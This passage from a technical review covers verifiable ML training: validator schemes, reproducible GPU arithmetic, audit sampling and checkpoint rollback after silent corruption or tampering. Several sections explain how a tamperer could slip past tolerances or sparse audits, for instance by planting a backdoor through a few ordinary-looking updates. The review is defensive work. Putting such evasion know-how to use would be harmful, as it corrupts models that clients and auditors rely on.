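One suggestion is to check less often as the loss falls, to save computation. That makes sense for faults that raise the loss, but a tamperer whose changes don't affect the loss would face fewer and fewer checks.

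### Validators chosen by lot

Both schemes need a trusted coordinator. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* removes it, so that strangers can train a model together even if almost half of them are malicious. Each step works roughly as follows:

1. Each participant computes a gradient from a batch that a public random seed determines, so nobody can pick convenient data.
2. Everyone broadcasts hashes of their gradients and then combines the gradients, with a limit on how far any one of them can pull the result.
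3. The participants jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or steer. It selects the validators and the participant that each one will check.
4. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step.
5. If the validator reports a mismatch, everyone else recomputes the gradient and compares it with the hash. They ban the target if its gradient was wrong, and the accuser if it was right.

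The limit in the second step, called centred clipping, replaces the average with the point x that satisfies

Σ (gᵢ − x) × min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

where gᵢ is participant i's gradient and τ is the limit. A gradient further than τ from x counts as if it were only τ away. If 15 participants send the same gradient and a sixteenth sends an enormous one, the result moves by at most τ/15. Clipping limits the damage in a single step, and the random checks limit the number of steps in which an attacker can do it.

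In the main test, 16 participants trained a small image classifier. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. The others had usually banned all seven within 150 steps. One validator per step was enough against every attack except one, in which the attackers kept their gradients within the normal range of variation. Stopping that attack took two validators per step, or an eighth of the total computation.

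The speed is plausible. If the draw is uniform and malicious validators never accuse anyone, one validator per step should take about 37 steps on average to find all seven attackers. But these attackers were easy to catch because they attacked constantly. An attacker who tampered in only one step would have had less than a 4% chance of being checked by an honest validator.

Comparing hashes also assumes that honest participants compute bit-identical gradients. If participants use different GPUs, an honest one could compute a slightly different gradient and be banned for it.

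### Matching bits across three types of GPU

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses the case where a client pays a trainer for a model and later asks an auditor to repeat the training on a different type of GPU. If the trainer's and auditor's results differ, a judge with very little computing power must be able to tell who is right.

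The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output to 32 bits before passing it on. Differences between GPUs affect mainly the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding normally removes them. Rounding fails to remove them when the trainer's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both round to two decimal places, and the trainer gets 0.12501 while the auditor gets 0.12499. The trainer rounds to 0.13 and the auditor to 0.12, and the two runs diverge from there.

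The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding decisions. In this example it logs "up", and the auditor rounds up as well. But the auditor shouldn't copy every decision. If the trainer gets 0.12001 and the auditor 0.11999, both round to 0.12 without the log, but an auditor who followed the trainer's "down" would get 0.11. So the trainer logs a direction only when a value is far enough from its rounded result, and otherwise logs "ignore". A search finds a suitable threshold for each type of layer.

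Every few steps, the trainer and auditor also hash the model's parameters and store the hashes in a Merkle tree. Each leaf is the hash of one checkpoint, and each higher node is the hash of the two nodes below it, so the top hash depends on every checkpoint. If the top hashes match, the two runs agree. If they differ, the parties compare the nodes below and follow the earliest branch that differs. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need ten rounds to find the first one that differs. The judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one.

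The researchers tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and all the runs matched exactly.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
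| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log, one byte per decision | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Decisions the auditor had to correct | About 25 | About 21 |

The trainer's full slowdown is probably greater than 1.2 to 1.4 times, because the baseline leaves out the rounding and logging but seems to include the 64-bit arithmetic, which these GPUs perform much more slowly than 32-bit. Storage is a bigger obstacle. At 20 MB per step, the GPT-2 log would reach 2 terabytes after 100,000 steps, and the auditor needs almost none of it. For ResNet-50, only about 25 of the roughly 456 million decisions the trainer records per step change anything, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

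The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom to influence the result, because the auditor follows its directions near the boundaries. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is small. Models trained on different GPUs differed by about 1.1 in their parameters, compared with 133 for models that saw the same data in a different order. A client who would accept any data order should therefore have little reason to worry, although the researchers say the question needs more study.

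The guarantee holds if at least one of the client's auditors is honest. Each run used a single GPU, and the researchers left distributed training for later work.

The trainer can instead produce a cryptographic proof that it computed correctly, so that nobody has to repeat the work. According to a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, such a proof took 22 minutes in 2024 for one training step of a small image model, while their own method took six seconds.

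### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) forces every GPU to add in the same order instead of using a rounding log. The client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee works in two phases to find out who is wrong.

In the first phase, each provider sends hashes of a series of checkpoints. The referee finds the first interval in which the providers' hashes differ, the providers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and the process repeats until a single training step remains. With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers repeat about 5% of the training. With 100, they repeat about 1% but need several terabytes of storage for a model with eight billion parameters.

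In the second phase, the providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. There are three possibilities:

- They performed different operations, in which case the referee consults the client's specification.
- They used different inputs, in which case the referee traces the input back to a checkpoint or an earlier operation that both accept.
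- They got different outputs from the same inputs, in which case the referee recomputes that one operation.

Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The checkpoint hash in the first phase is built from the operation hashes in the second, so a provider cannot change its claims between the two phases.

One honest provider is enough, however many others are dishonest, so s + 1 copies can now recover the correct result as well as expose a wrong one. DRACO's proof of the 2s + 1 limit still holds, because it applies to a coordinator who can only compare answers, while Verde's referee can check a small piece of arithmetic. If every provider is dishonest, the referee will still accept a wrong result.

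The fixed order of addition made training a Llama model with one billion parameters 67% slower on an A100 GPU and 374% slower on an older T4. With two providers on A100s, the client pays for about 3.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Arun and colleagues contrast their method with a rounding log that takes 18 MB per step, which they attribute to a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model in that test had only 117 million parameters, so a larger one would probably need a much bigger log.

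### Larger audited runs

Verde was tested on one GPU at a time. Its developer, Gensyn, has since extended the approach to a cluster by training OPEN-1B, the model described earlier whose training anyone can replay on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 48 H100 GPUs for 80,957 steps, using 400 billion tokens. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the state at every step.

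To replay a step, a single machine works through each GPU's share in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. At the speeds reported for the cluster, replaying one step should take about 15 minutes on one H100, and replaying the full run should take about 21,000 GPU-hours. To check a step halfway between two checkpoints, an auditor must also replay the 50 steps before it.

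No single auditor is likely to audit the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work. A thousand auditors with an H100 each could cover it in about a day. Full coverage leaves no update unchecked for a tamperer to exploit, but it requires enough auditors to take part and report honestly.

Hashing the state took about six seconds per step and slowed training by 22%. The researchers expect to remove most of this slowdown by hashing on the GPU. They also trained with 8-bit numbers because their reproducible bfloat16 arithmetic was even slower, and the loss ended about 0.2 higher than in an ordinary bfloat16 run.

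Audits of fine-tuning have covered larger models, partly because they can require less storage and hashing. ReplayAudit uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, so there is much less data to save and hash. ReplayAudit also requires the auditor to have the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer.

| Method | Largest test | Auditor's hardware | Cost of making training repeatable |
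|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 117 million parameters, one GPU | Three NVIDIA types | 1.4 times the step time, plus the log |
| Arun and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters, one GPU | Different NVIDIA types | 2.3 times the running time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Full training, 1.6 billion parameters, 48 GPUs | Almost any, including laptops | About 5 times the running time |
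| Xia, Xu and Wang | LoRA fine-tuning, 14 billion parameters | Same GPU type and software | 13% to 50% more time (7 billion parameters) |

In the last of these tests, all 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit. None of the tests used nearly as many GPUs as the largest training runs, which use thousands. ByteDance's deterministic settings work at that scale, but so far the company has used them to find faults on its own machines, not to provide evidence to outsiders.

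### The room that a tolerance leaves

Exact comparison adds a lot of overhead on mixed hardware, so several protocols accept small differences. A tamperer can therefore make small changes without being detected. Srivastava and colleagues note that some dishonest training records have passed checks against a numerical threshold.

Voting also becomes less reliable when copies only have to match within a tolerance. Suppose three copies of a number are 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the tolerance is 1. The second copy agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other, so there is no clear majority. Requiring exact matches avoids this problem, because two copies that equal a third also equal each other.

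The newer protocols limit the room for tampering in different ways. In *SciCheck*, the auditor replays a segment and measures how far the result is from the committed parameters, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment. This is stricter than a fixed limit when the parameters are changing slowly. *OVIG* (2026) calibrates its limit for a replay of a given length, but it doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state.

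*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses how small deviations add up. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to alter. The protected part recomputes gradients for randomly selected steps and stops training if a difference exceeds the tolerance. It also keeps a running total of the deviations it has let through, and certifies the model only if that total stays within a limit.

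Yao and colleagues' TAO, the system whose error limits were attacked in the earlier tests, narrows a dispute to a single operation, much as Verde does. It then decides the dispute either by checking the operation against the loose theoretical error limit or by having a committee vote using the tighter measured limits, which brings back the need for an honest majority.

### Sparse sampling and a single decisive update

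Even a perfect comparison can catch a bad step only if the auditor checks that step, and a sparse sample usually misses a single bad step, as the earlier sampling formula showed. In Xia, Xu and Wang's test, which sampled ten of 200 steps and had a checkpoint every five steps, replaying the steps before each sampled step raised the chance of covering at least one of five bad steps from 23% to 55%.

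They also tried to improve the selection by taking most of the sample from steps with unusual changes in the loss or unusually large or small updates. The table shows how many steps an auditor must sample from a 100-step run for a 90% chance of selecting a bad one.

| Tampering | Random sample | Guided sample | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high, 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
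| Learning rate four times too high, 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Skipped updates, 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The skipped updates didn't stand out, so guided sampling selected the wrong updates to check. The researchers also knew which steps were bad when they set these sample sizes, and a real auditor wouldn't. The provider also writes the records used to choose which updates to check. Guided sampling can save time against careless cheating, but an auditor who expects an intelligent opponent should rely on the randomly chosen part of the sample.

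How much harm one step can do depends on who controls it. An attacker with one replica among hundreds has limited influence, especially with centred clipping, but a provider who controls the whole cluster can write any parameters. An auditor with access to every saved state could at least rule out a huge jump in a single step. With common AdamW settings, no sequence of gradients can make one update move a parameter by more than about 7.3 times the learning rate, apart from weight decay, so a larger change must be false. The provider would have to spread a large change over many steps, and a sampled audit is much more likely to include at least one of them.

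Subtler tampering would still pass. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Those data points might affect only a handful of updates, all of ordinary size. Sparse sampling is a good defence against a provider who skips a tenth of the work to save money, but catching one who needs to corrupt only a few updates requires checking nearly every update.

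Sampling can still deter a tamperer who has a lot to lose. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected penalty outweighs the gain when the penalty is more than 20 times the gain. This works only if the penalty can be enforced and the tamperer doesn't value the gain enough to accept almost any risk.

### Audits between rivals

Some researchers propose sampled recomputation as a way for countries to check each other's AI development. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests placing devices on a data centre's network cables that commit to a record of all its work. The other side would later pick random samples, and several different kinds of hardware would recompute them in a sealed environment that releases only an agreed result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements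 About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which it calls "a tall order".

Accidental corruption makes such audits harder, because a mismatch doesn't show whether somebody cheated. At the rate ByteDance measured, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have a silent corruption incident about every 20 hours. An audit of 1% of its work would encounter one roughly every 12 weeks, even if the operator were honest. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with more disclosure at each stage until they can attribute it to a fault or to cheating. They may be unable to do so if a GPU fails too rarely for them to reproduce the error.

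## How far back to roll after corruption is found

When an alarm or an audit exposes a bad update, engineers have to decide how much training to discard. The safe point to return to is the last state saved before the first corrupted step, because the last checkpoint before the alarm may already contain the error. Zheng and colleagues recorded both the loss and the individual tensor values on defective GPUs, and the values went wrong well before the loss did, so a checkpoint saved in between would have looked healthy judging by the loss.

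### How many checkpoints to keep

Suppose a job saves a checkpoint every C steps, and an alarm always comes within L steps of the corruption. If the job checks each step before saving, an error in step e can contaminate only the checkpoints saved after steps e to e + L − 1. Those L steps include at most L/C checkpoints, rounded up. The job also needs one checkpoint from before the error, so the number to keep is

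⌈L/C⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With L = 109 and C = 50, L/C is 2.18, which rounds up to 3, so the job must keep four. These are the best and worst cases for an error that takes the full 109 steps to raise an alarm:

| Corrupted step | Alarm | Contaminated checkpoints | Safe checkpoint | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 510 | 450, 500 | 400 | 110 |
| 450 | 559 | 450, 500, 550 | 400 | 159 |

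At ten seconds per step, the job loses between 18 and 27 minutes. If L is no larger than C, the formula gives two checkpoints, the number that *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) recommends for that case.

L is hard to know. The 109-step figure is the average delay of the gradient-norm alarm in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so some alarms must have taken longer. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with that average, between 16% and 25% of alarms would come after the job had deleted its last safe checkpoint. Reducing that to 1% would take 12 checkpoints. *When is multi-version checkpointing needed?* (Lu, Zheng and Chien, 2013) found a similar range for supercomputers, where acceptable coverage may take anywhere from two checkpoints to more than a dozen.

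Saving checkpoints more often can raise the risk of having no good one to roll back to, if the number kept stays the same. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) models a ten-day job that keeps three checkpoints and has an error about every nine hours, detected after 17 minutes on average. When saving takes ten minutes, the most efficient interval is about 100 minutes, and the chance that the job is ever left without a good checkpoint is about 1 in 2,600. When saving takes one minute, the most efficient interval falls to about half an hour, so the three checkpoints cover much less time and the chance rises to 1 in 2.

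One remedy is to space the checkpoints unevenly, which Aupy and colleagues suggest as future work. A job that keeps checkpoints roughly 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps old can go back 1,600 steps, while six checkpoints spaced 50 steps apart would cover only about 300. But the job may have to repeat more good steps, because the older checkpoints are further apart.

### The best interval between verified checkpoints

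A job can avoid this risk by verifying its state before each save. If the check is perfect, every checkpoint is good and the job needs only the latest one.

Let W be the training time between checkpoints, V the time to verify, K the time to save and r the number of errors per second. As a share of useful training time, there are two kinds of overhead:

- Verifying and saving add (V + K)/W.
- Repeating spoiled work adds rW. An error occurs in a fraction rW of intervals, and the check finds it only at the end, so the job has to repeat all W seconds.

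The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

W = √((V + K)/r)

and a total overhead of 2√((V + K)r). Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give the same formula. For crashes, the standard Young/Daly formula is √(2K/r). The factor of 2 appears because engineers notice a crash at once, so on average it costs only half an interval.

Suppose verifying and saving together take 60 seconds and one error occurs every ten days (864,000 seconds). Then W = √(60 × 864,000) = 7,200 seconds, or two hours. Each kind of overhead is 0.83%, for a total of about 1.7%.

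Above all, this calculation assumes that verification catches every error. It also assumes that errors are too rare for two to occur in one interval, that none occur during verification or saving, and that reloading a checkpoint takes little time.

Large jobs also crash far more often than they suffer known silent corruption. *Checkmate* cites 419 failures in Meta's training of Llama 3, which over 54 days is one about every three hours. If c is the crash rate, the formula becomes

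W = √((V + K)/(r + c/2))

With the same 60 seconds, the best interval drops from two hours to 19 minutes, almost entirely because of the crashes. Verifying every checkpoint may be wasteful. In one of Aupy and colleagues' scenarios, where saving takes 6 seconds and verifying takes 100, verifying every third checkpoint is best. If a check fails, engineers can test the unverified checkpoints by binary search, which takes about four tests for 16 checkpoints.

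Slower detection alone is not a reason to change the checkpoint interval. Lu, Zheng and Chien concluded that the interval should be longer, but Aupy and colleagues showed that the earlier formula was wrong. Each error adds the detection delay to the running time once, however often the job saves, so the delay acts like extra downtime. The delay does affect how many checkpoints to keep, and it would justify a longer interval only if that number were limited.

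### What "verified" means in practice

Nobody has a perfect check that can verify training in a fixed 60 seconds. To be certain that a state is correct, engineers would have to use other hardware to recompute every step since the last verified state. V would then grow in proportion to W, and verification would roughly double the computation.

Checks that use less compute miss some errors. For example, if every replica has applied the same wrong gradient, their weight hashes still match. A checkpoint marked "verified" may therefore still be corrupted. If a check misses one in ten corrupted states, those states will be marked as verified, and the job may then delete its last good checkpoint.

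*Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) analyses checks that can miss an error at first but always catch it within a fixed number of steps. Its rule for how many checkpoints to keep matches the one above. When a check detects an error, the job returns to the oldest checkpoint, because any newer one might contain an error that the check had not yet caught. A check with a 20% chance of catching an error at each step would miss about one error in a million for 62 steps in a row.

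The model relies on errors becoming easier to detect as the calculation continues. That is reasonable for many scientific simulations but doubtful for training. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately altered tensor values, the effect on the loss became harder to see over thousands of steps. There is no limit on how long a loss alarm could take to detect errors like that, so no fixed number of checkpoints is guaranteed to include one from before the error.

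Saving and restoring can also hide an error. Poolside writes each checkpoint from a single replica, and after a restart, one replica loads the file and sends the weights to all the others. If the replica that wrote the file made an error in its optimizer step, its hash would differ from the others before the restart, but afterwards every replica would hold the same wrong weights and the hashes would match. Engineers should therefore compare hashes immediately before each save.

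### The cost of contaminated checkpoints

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much computation an incident at ByteDance takes, depending on how often a defective GPU visibly changes the loss. The estimates use records from on-call engineers. The last two columns of the table are shares of the computation for a full training run.

| How often the fault is visible | Expected steps | Contaminated checkpoints | Retraining | Debugging |
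|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1 in 10 | About 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1 in 100 | About 100 | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

Zheng and colleagues call the estimates optimistic, and the last retraining figure looks far too low. In the first three rows, retraining rises by 0.001% per additional step, which implies a run of about 100,000 steps. Going back 10,000 steps would then repeat about 10% of the run, not the 1.51% in the table. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

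Even so, debugging costs more than retraining in every row, usually at least ten times as much. This supports ByteDance's practice of restarting the job before finding the defective GPU.

### Restoring the optimizer state

Restoring only the parameters isn't enough, because the optimizer's running averages still contain the bad gradient. Suppose the gradient for one parameter is always 0.001, except for one corrupted value of −0.1. With common AdamW settings (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999), and with the parameters restored but not the optimizer state, the next updates go wrong in two ways:

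- The first update is about 2.4 times its normal size and in the wrong direction, because the average of past gradients is still negative.
- After 50 steps, the direction is right again, but the update is only about 30% of its normal size. The average of squared gradients is still about ten times too high, and it takes more than 2,000 further steps to fall to twice its normal value.

Resetting the averages to zero would remove the bad gradient but also discard the correct history. Altenbernd and colleagues discuss an existing technique that resets the average of past gradients only for parameters whose gradients have spiked. They leave open whether it would help with hardware faults, which can corrupt many gradients at once and so trigger many resets.

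Both running averages should therefore come from the same checkpoint as the parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the parameters and averages take 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### PaLM and skipping data

Google's engineers used a simpler procedure in 2022 when training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. The loss spiked about 20 times during the run, despite gradient clipping. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches of data. The loss did not spike again at the same point.

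When the engineers trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike. They concluded that the spikes came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the model, not from bad data alone.

As a response to possible hardware corruption, this procedure has two weaknesses. First, 100 steps may not be far enough. If alarm delays were exponentially distributed with a mean of 109 steps, about 40% of errors would be more than 100 steps old when the alarm fired. Second, skipping data removes a useful test. A deterministic replay of the same batches on other machines can separate a hardware fault from a data problem, but if engineers change the data and the machines together, they can't tell which change helped. It makes more sense to replay the original batches first and skip them only if the spike returns.

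### Saving after every step

Checkmate updates a checkpoint after every training step without interrupting the GPUs. In data-parallel training, the network already carries the summed gradients, so Checkmate has the switches copy them to a separate group of ordinary processors. These processors hold a "shadow" copy of the model and update it with the same optimizer step as the GPUs.

In a test with 12 GPU machines and four shadow machines, training ran about as fast as it did with no checkpoints at all. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, the researchers estimated the cost of checkpointing and of repeating work after crashes:

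| Method | GPU-hours wasted |
|---|---|
| Conventional checkpoint every 30 minutes | 1.7 million |
| Conventional checkpoint every 32 steps, the best interval | Over 300,000 |
| Checkmate, every step | 4,367, plus 166,000 hours on the shadow machines |

This is a large saving for crashes, but it helps much less with silent corruption. The shadow copy receives the same summed gradient as the GPUs, so a wrong gradient corrupts both. The shadow copy could expose an error in a GPU's optimizer step, because it performs that step separately, but only if both kinds of processor round the same way.

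The shadow copy also holds only the latest state, so the operator would need an older snapshot to go back 159 steps. A few old checkpoints are therefore more useful against silent corruption than a very recent one. Storing one snapshot and every gradient since then would also make it possible to rebuild any step in between, but for a model with 70 billion parameters, 159 gradients take up about 22 terabytes, while four ordinary checkpoints take up about 3.4 terabytes.

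### Choosing a remedy

There are four main options once a check has found an error:

| Remedy | When it is suitable | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Discard and recompute the current step | The check finished before the optimizer ran, or the previous state is still in memory | 1 |
| Restore a checkpoint | A checkpoint from before the first error exists | 110 to 159 in the earlier example |
| Replay forward from a trusted state | Nobody knows which step went wrong first, and the software is deterministic | All steps since the trusted state |
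| Continue | The error was accidental and brief, and much of the run remains | 0 |

The first option takes the least compute, and it worked in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments. But it requires a check that finishes almost immediately, so a loss alarm usually comes too late.

If engineers replay the whole job from a trusted checkpoint on healthy machines, the replay is also the corrected training run. Comparing its fingerprints with those saved from the original run shows where the original first went wrong. The only wasted work is repeating the good steps before that point.

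The case for continuing rests on evidence that training partly repairs itself. Each new gradient starts from the damaged parameters, so later updates tend to reduce any damage that raises the loss. Altenbernd and colleagues introduced a fault at step 500 of a 1,000-step run and varied how long it lasted:

| Length of fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| No fault | 4.30 |
| 1 step | 4.30 |
| 3 steps | 4.31 |
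| 5 steps | 4.32 |
| 7 steps | 4.33 |
| 9 steps | 4.35 |

Clean runs varied by about 0.006, so the one-step fault had no measurable effect 500 steps later, but the longer faults did. In the tests of individual matrix operations, the parameters always ended up different from those of the clean run, even when the loss was normal, so a recovered loss doesn't mean the model is back on its original path.

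Poolside's experience also suggests that a large model can recover, since training continued after a short correction period once the faulty machine was gone. But Poolside doesn't compare the result with a clean run, so some lasting damage is possible. Recovery also takes time, and in the fine-tuning run described earlier, where the loss spiked near the end, the finished model scored zero.

Restoring a safe checkpoint is usually worth the extra time, because it also removes damage that the loss doesn't show. In Altenbernd and colleagues' longer experiments, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, compared with the 110 to 159 steps lost by restoring a checkpoint in the earlier example. The difference is only about 100 steps, or 17 minutes at ten seconds per step. Continuing without a rollback becomes more reasonable when the last safe checkpoint is thousands of steps old and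 the model still performs normally on a broad set of tests.

### When nobody knows when the corruption began

A GPU might fail a routine test after months of use, with no earlier alarm to show when its errors began. Benoit and colleagues point out that without a detector, the only safe response is to restart from the beginning, because any saved state could be corrupt.

Deliberate tampering creates the same problem even when there is an alarm. The formulas above assume random errors with a predictable delay, but an attacker can choose when to begin and keep the changes too small to notice, so the first corrupted update to be caught may be the hundredth one made. The attacker may also have altered the saved checkpoints and their fingerprints.

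The safe point to roll back to is the last state that somebody has independently recomputed from a trusted state, using trusted code and data. The recomputation must cover every step in between, because a correctly computed step can still build on an altered state.

Suppose an auditor has recomputed the first 20,000 steps in full and 1% of the steps since then, and finds an altered update at step 41,000. The safe point to roll back to is step 20,000, even if every step sampled between then and step 41,000 passed, because a 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of catching any of ten altered steps.

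The later work may still be recoverable if the provider sealed its checkpoints during training. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, steps 20,001 to 41,000 form 420 intervals, which auditors can recompute in parallel on different machines. Recomputing each interval from its starting checkpoint must reproduce the next sealed checkpoint exactly. The checkpoint at the start of the first interval that fails is the new safe point. This takes about as much computation as repeating the 21,000 steps, but much less time, because ordinary training must finish each step before starting the next.

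Continuing to train without rolling back is a poor choice after tampering. Further training tends to repair damage that raises the loss, but an attacker can choose changes that don't raise it. For example, a backdoor triggered only by a rare phrase hardly affects the loss on ordinary text, so later updates may leave it in place.
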